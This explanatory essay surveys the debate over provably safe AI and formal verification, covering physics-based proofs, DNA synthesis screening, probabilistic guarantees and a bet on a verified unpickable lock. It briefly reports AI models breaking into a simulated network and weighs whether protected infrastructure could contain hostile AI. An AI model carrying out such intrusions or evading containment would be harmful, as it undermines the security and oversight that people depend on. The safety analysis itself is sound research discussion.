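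Another commenter defended the physics, arguing that the Standard Model would give the right freezing point if run on a computer of unlimited power. Gravity between molecules is far too weak to matter, and the forces inside the nucleus only determine which nuclei exist. That leaves the interactions between nuclei, electrons and light. Two very different measurements of the constant that governs these interactions agree to about one part in 100 million.

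The commenter also denied that scientists secretly adjust their simulations to match experiments. For decades, the standard method underestimated the energy needed to free an electron in a semiconductor. Everyone knew this, but researchers kept reporting the wrong values it gave.

These two commenters disagreed less than it seems. The defender claimed only that the laws of physics are correct, and said the critic was probably right about formal verification. A proof about a lock needs equations short enough to reason with. Those equations contain measured quantities, such as the stiffness of brass, and hold only within a limited range of temperatures and forces. An attacker can push the lock outside that range without violating any law of physics, just as Rowhammer flips bits in a memory chip.

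### Bounds instead of predictions

Dickson's figures about cells matter less if a proof doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen. Omohundro's example of such a proof uses a weight of mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k*. If *x* is the weight's distance from its resting point, the spring gives it an acceleration *a* such that *ma* = −*kx*. Its energy at speed *v* is ½*mv*<sup>2</sup> + ½*kx*<sup>2</sup>, which changes at the rate *v*(*ma* + *kx*). Since *ma* = −*kx*, the bracket is always zero and the energy never changes. With a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre and half a joule of energy, the weight can never move more than 10 centimetres from its resting point.

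This is an invariant, like the statement about the counter in the login proof. For more complicated machines, engineers look for a quantity that starts low, never rises as the machine moves, and is high in every unsafe state. Ammann hopes AI systems can train neural networks to calculate such quantities when people can't find a formula, for example to show that a network controlling a power grid keeps it stable. As with proofs, finding the quantity may be very hard, but checking it is much easier.

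The method still needs a correct description of the machine and its attackers. Somebody who pushes the weight adds energy to it, so a proof that covers this attacker has to assume a limit on how hard and how long they can push. Nobody has found a quantity like energy that separates harmless viral infections from deadly ones in the human body.

Omohundro also argued that engineers could write their existing rules in a language such as Lean. Mechanical engineers already have tables of material properties and precise equations for bridges. An AI system could then submit a bridge design with a proof that it follows the rules, and the buyer wouldn't have to trust the designer. Chip makers already use similar proofs for parts of their designs, though they still rely heavily on simulation for whole chips. In one case, a computer took 7.5 hours to prove that a circuit for dividing numbers was correct.

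A critic objected that the rules for building bridges work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could obey every rule and exploit whatever the rules overlook. Omohundro agreed that today's rules would not stop a powerful adversary. He sees them as a starting point, to which engineers would add proofs that no attack available to a stated class of attackers can succeed.

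Powerful AI attackers look more plausible now than they did in 2024. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run. However, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake made the models' task easier.

Proofs about a design also leave out many causes of failure in practice. In 2024, a container ship lost power and knocked down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. One commenter pointed out that a safe voyage also depends on managers who don't cut costs, shipbuilders who follow the plans and crews who maintain the engines. Omohundro expects robots to take over much of this work and follow formal rules at every stage. That could help, but a proof cannot establish this forecast about the whole economy.

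### Safe from others, harmless to others

Most successful security proofs show that a system is safe from other people, and it is usually much harder to prove that the system won't harm them. To illustrate why, one commenter gave the example of a program that communicates with other computers. Its programmer could prove that it never overflows a buffer or runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But the program might send an old database server on the internet a series of ordinary requests that triggers an undiscovered flaw in that server. To prove that this will never happen, the programmer would need to know the code of every server the program might contact, including the flaws.

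To prove a design *d* safe from others, the builder has to show that Safe(*d*, *a*) is true for every attack *a*, and can examine all of *d* to do so. To prove *d* harmless to others, the builder has to show that nothing it sends will damage any outside system *s*. If *s* can be any imaginable system, this is false for every program that sends anything, because for any message there could be a server that crashes on receiving it. If *s* covers only existing systems, the builder has to find out what they are and how they work.

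Software engineers can get around this by dividing the responsibility. The program's author proves that it sends only requests that the rules of the connection allow, and the server's owner proves that the server can cope with any allowed request. The old database server stays vulnerable until somebody replaces it, but if everyone did this, the ordinary requests in the example could no longer crash anything. Omohundro's plan is similar, since he wants to protect every important system instead of proving that everything else is harmless to it.

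This solution isn't available in biology because nobody can redesign human cells to cope with every permitted piece of DNA. There is also no list of what a body must withstand. A proof that a sequence is harmless would have to cover everything it could do as part of a virus, inside a cell or in combination with other sequences.

Some of the people who disagreed about DNA were therefore discussing different proposals. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of an AI system that verifies that a sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set limit. That verification requires a model of how molecules cause disease, so Dickson's objections apply to it. They don't apply to Omohundro's approved list, or to a machine that can't make named pathogens, because such a machine only has to compare strings of letters.

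A list of banned sequences is easy to get around, however. The smallpox genome has about 186,000 letters, so there are 558,000 ways to change one of them and about 156 billion ways to change two. Some of these variants would presumably be just as dangerous. A list of approved sequences doesn't have this weakness, but it blocks every sequence that nobody has reviewed, including the new ones that many biologists need. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined an invitation to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, asked its supporters, as an exercise, to write a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks unsafe outcomes but still allows the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist known for his work on altering wild species.

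### Rules for voting and persuasion

Omohundro wants similar guarantees for social institutions such as voting, money and contracts. Some of their rules are easy to state exactly. In quadratic voting, for example, *n* votes on one question cost *n*<sup>2</sup> credits, so someone with 100 credits can cast ten votes. A programmer could prove that the software charges credits and counts votes correctly. But someone who spreads the same credits over 100 false identities can cast 100 votes, even though the proof about the software is still valid.

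A critic with experience in cryptography doubted that anyone could soon define attacks on society in general, because cryptographers had needed decades to define ideas that seemed much simpler. Omohundro replied that the first step was more modest, and that people should at least be sure that computers follow their chosen rules. The critic found this more feasible but said it would not address many dangers, including AI-designed biological weapons, and so was no alternative to pausing AI development.

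Deception is even harder to define. Dickson noted that a genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context, so proving that it is authentic doesn't show whether it is misleading. Ammann's programme includes social scientists who study how groups with different interests could agree on acceptable risks. Their work may produce a specification that more people accept, but that agreement would not be a mathematical result.

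### When failures aren't random

Dalrymple and colleagues count a limit on the probability of harm as a guarantee, so their framework doesn't require certainty. Dickson replied that a guarantee allowing a 1 percent chance of making a dangerous pathogen would be of little interest. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Dickson asked for an example of a useful guarantee that falls well short of certainty.

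Provable guarantees can also be useful when nobody is trying to cause the failure. A hospital that runs out of a common drug on 1 percent of days would benefit from a supply plan that provably halves that figure. The pharmaceutical models that ARIA funds could eventually support such guarantees.

Testing can provide probabilities too, if future conditions resemble the tests. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This is somewhat optimistic, because a car with exactly that failure rate would pass the test 37 percent of the time. The result supports 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below three per million miles. They add that the failure rate could later rise, because other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars.

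Engineers often make failure very unlikely by adding a backup. If a ship has two power supplies that each fail on one voyage in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both will fail on about one voyage in a million. That calculation doesn't hold if an attacker can switch off both supplies through the same control software.

Omohundro made this distinction himself. Ordinary probability is enough for events that an adversary can't influence, but some events only look random. Engineers know how strong steel beams usually are, for example, but an adversary who interferes with their manufacture can make them fail under particular loads.

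A proof can treat the failure of a bridge's beam as one of the attacker's possible moves and require the bridge to stand whatever the attacker does. The designer may have to add supports, or may find that the bridge no longer meets the requirement. Probability remains useful against an attacker who can neither see nor influence the random choice. This is why a long random key can protect a message even though a lucky guess at the key would reveal it.

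### A lock that nobody can pick

In 2024, Ben Goldhaber, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and Omohundro listed 14 projects that could test these ideas. Some are software tools, such as translators between proof languages and a library of reusable specifications. Others are physical, including sensors that reveal tampering, a provably secure camera system, a formal model of mechanical engineering, and a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked.

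In an ordinary lock, the same parts sense the key's shape and check whether it is correct, so a lockpicker can probe them for clues about the correct shape. Omohundro suggests using one mechanism to read the key and another, which nobody can reach through the keyhole, to compare it with the correct pattern.

The designer also has to define picking. One commenter asked whether it would include using an electronic device shaped like a key, with adjustable notches and pressure sensors. Such a device might try every possible key. If the lock had 1,000 possible keys and the device tried one each second, it would open the lock in less than 17 minutes. The proof would have to rule out such devices, or the lock would need many more possible keys.

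Hatfield-Dodds called the lock "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". He offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to ten to one, that nobody would attempt it or that the attempt would fail. As mentioned earlier, he also offered to bet against proofs about machine-learning methods. Omohundro declined to bet, saying he was arguing that the projects should happen, not that they would. He added that he saw no huge barriers to them.

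Another author of the framework, apparently Goldhaber, accepted the bet on the lock and staked $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless someone has produced a formally verified design and at least three working copies. If so, experts who know the design have until the end of 2027 to pick the lock. The person who accepted the bet later put his chances below 10 percent, because no relevant physical project had started in the previous six months. No such lock seems to have appeared since.

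If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody tried, the result will be better evidence of funding and priorities than of whether the lock is possible. The software half of Goldhaber and Omohundro's outlook has done better. They reported that many researchers expected AI systems to prove theorems as well as people with doctorates within about two years, and AI systems have since made progress on roughly that scale. But their hopeful scenario for 2025, in which AI rewrote the world's software and security holes rapidly disappeared, did not come true.

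### Disagreements of fact and of ambition

Dickson and Omohundro disagree partly about what the method is supposed to achieve. Dickson was responding to the 2023 paper, which describes AI systems that provably never lie or invent biological weapons. In his replies, Omohundro mostly defended locks, signatures and tamper-proof hardware, and he accepted that nobody can yet tell in general whether a DNA sequence is harmful. Dickson, for his part, expects formal verification to keep improving software, cars and drones. Experiments could resolve some of what remains, but other parts depend on what people want:

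| Question | Kind of disagreement | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Can a physical device be proved secure against skilled attackers? | Fact | A verified lock or tamper sensor that experts fail to defeat although they know the design; a series of serious, well-funded failures would count against it |
| Do the known laws of physics cover everyday machines? | Fact | A repeatable everyday experiment that contradicts them |
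| Can a model guarantee that a new DNA sequence is harmless? | Fact | One harmful sequence that the model passes would refute the guarantee; a good record on unseen sequences would support an estimate but not prove it |
| Is a machine limited to approved sequences good enough? | Ambition | A decision about how much research to give up for safety |
| Is a limit on the probability of harm good enough? | Ambition for accidents, fact for attacks | For accidents, agreement on an acceptable risk; for attacks, a test of whether an attacker can influence the supposedly random events |
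| Would protected infrastructure be enough to contain hostile AI? | Both | Agreement on which harms to prevent, then attacks on a complete protected network, including attempts to work around it |

ARIA's red team could begin to answer the last question for small pieces of network software before the programme ends in 2027. The lock would be a cheaper test of the first question, if somebody built it.
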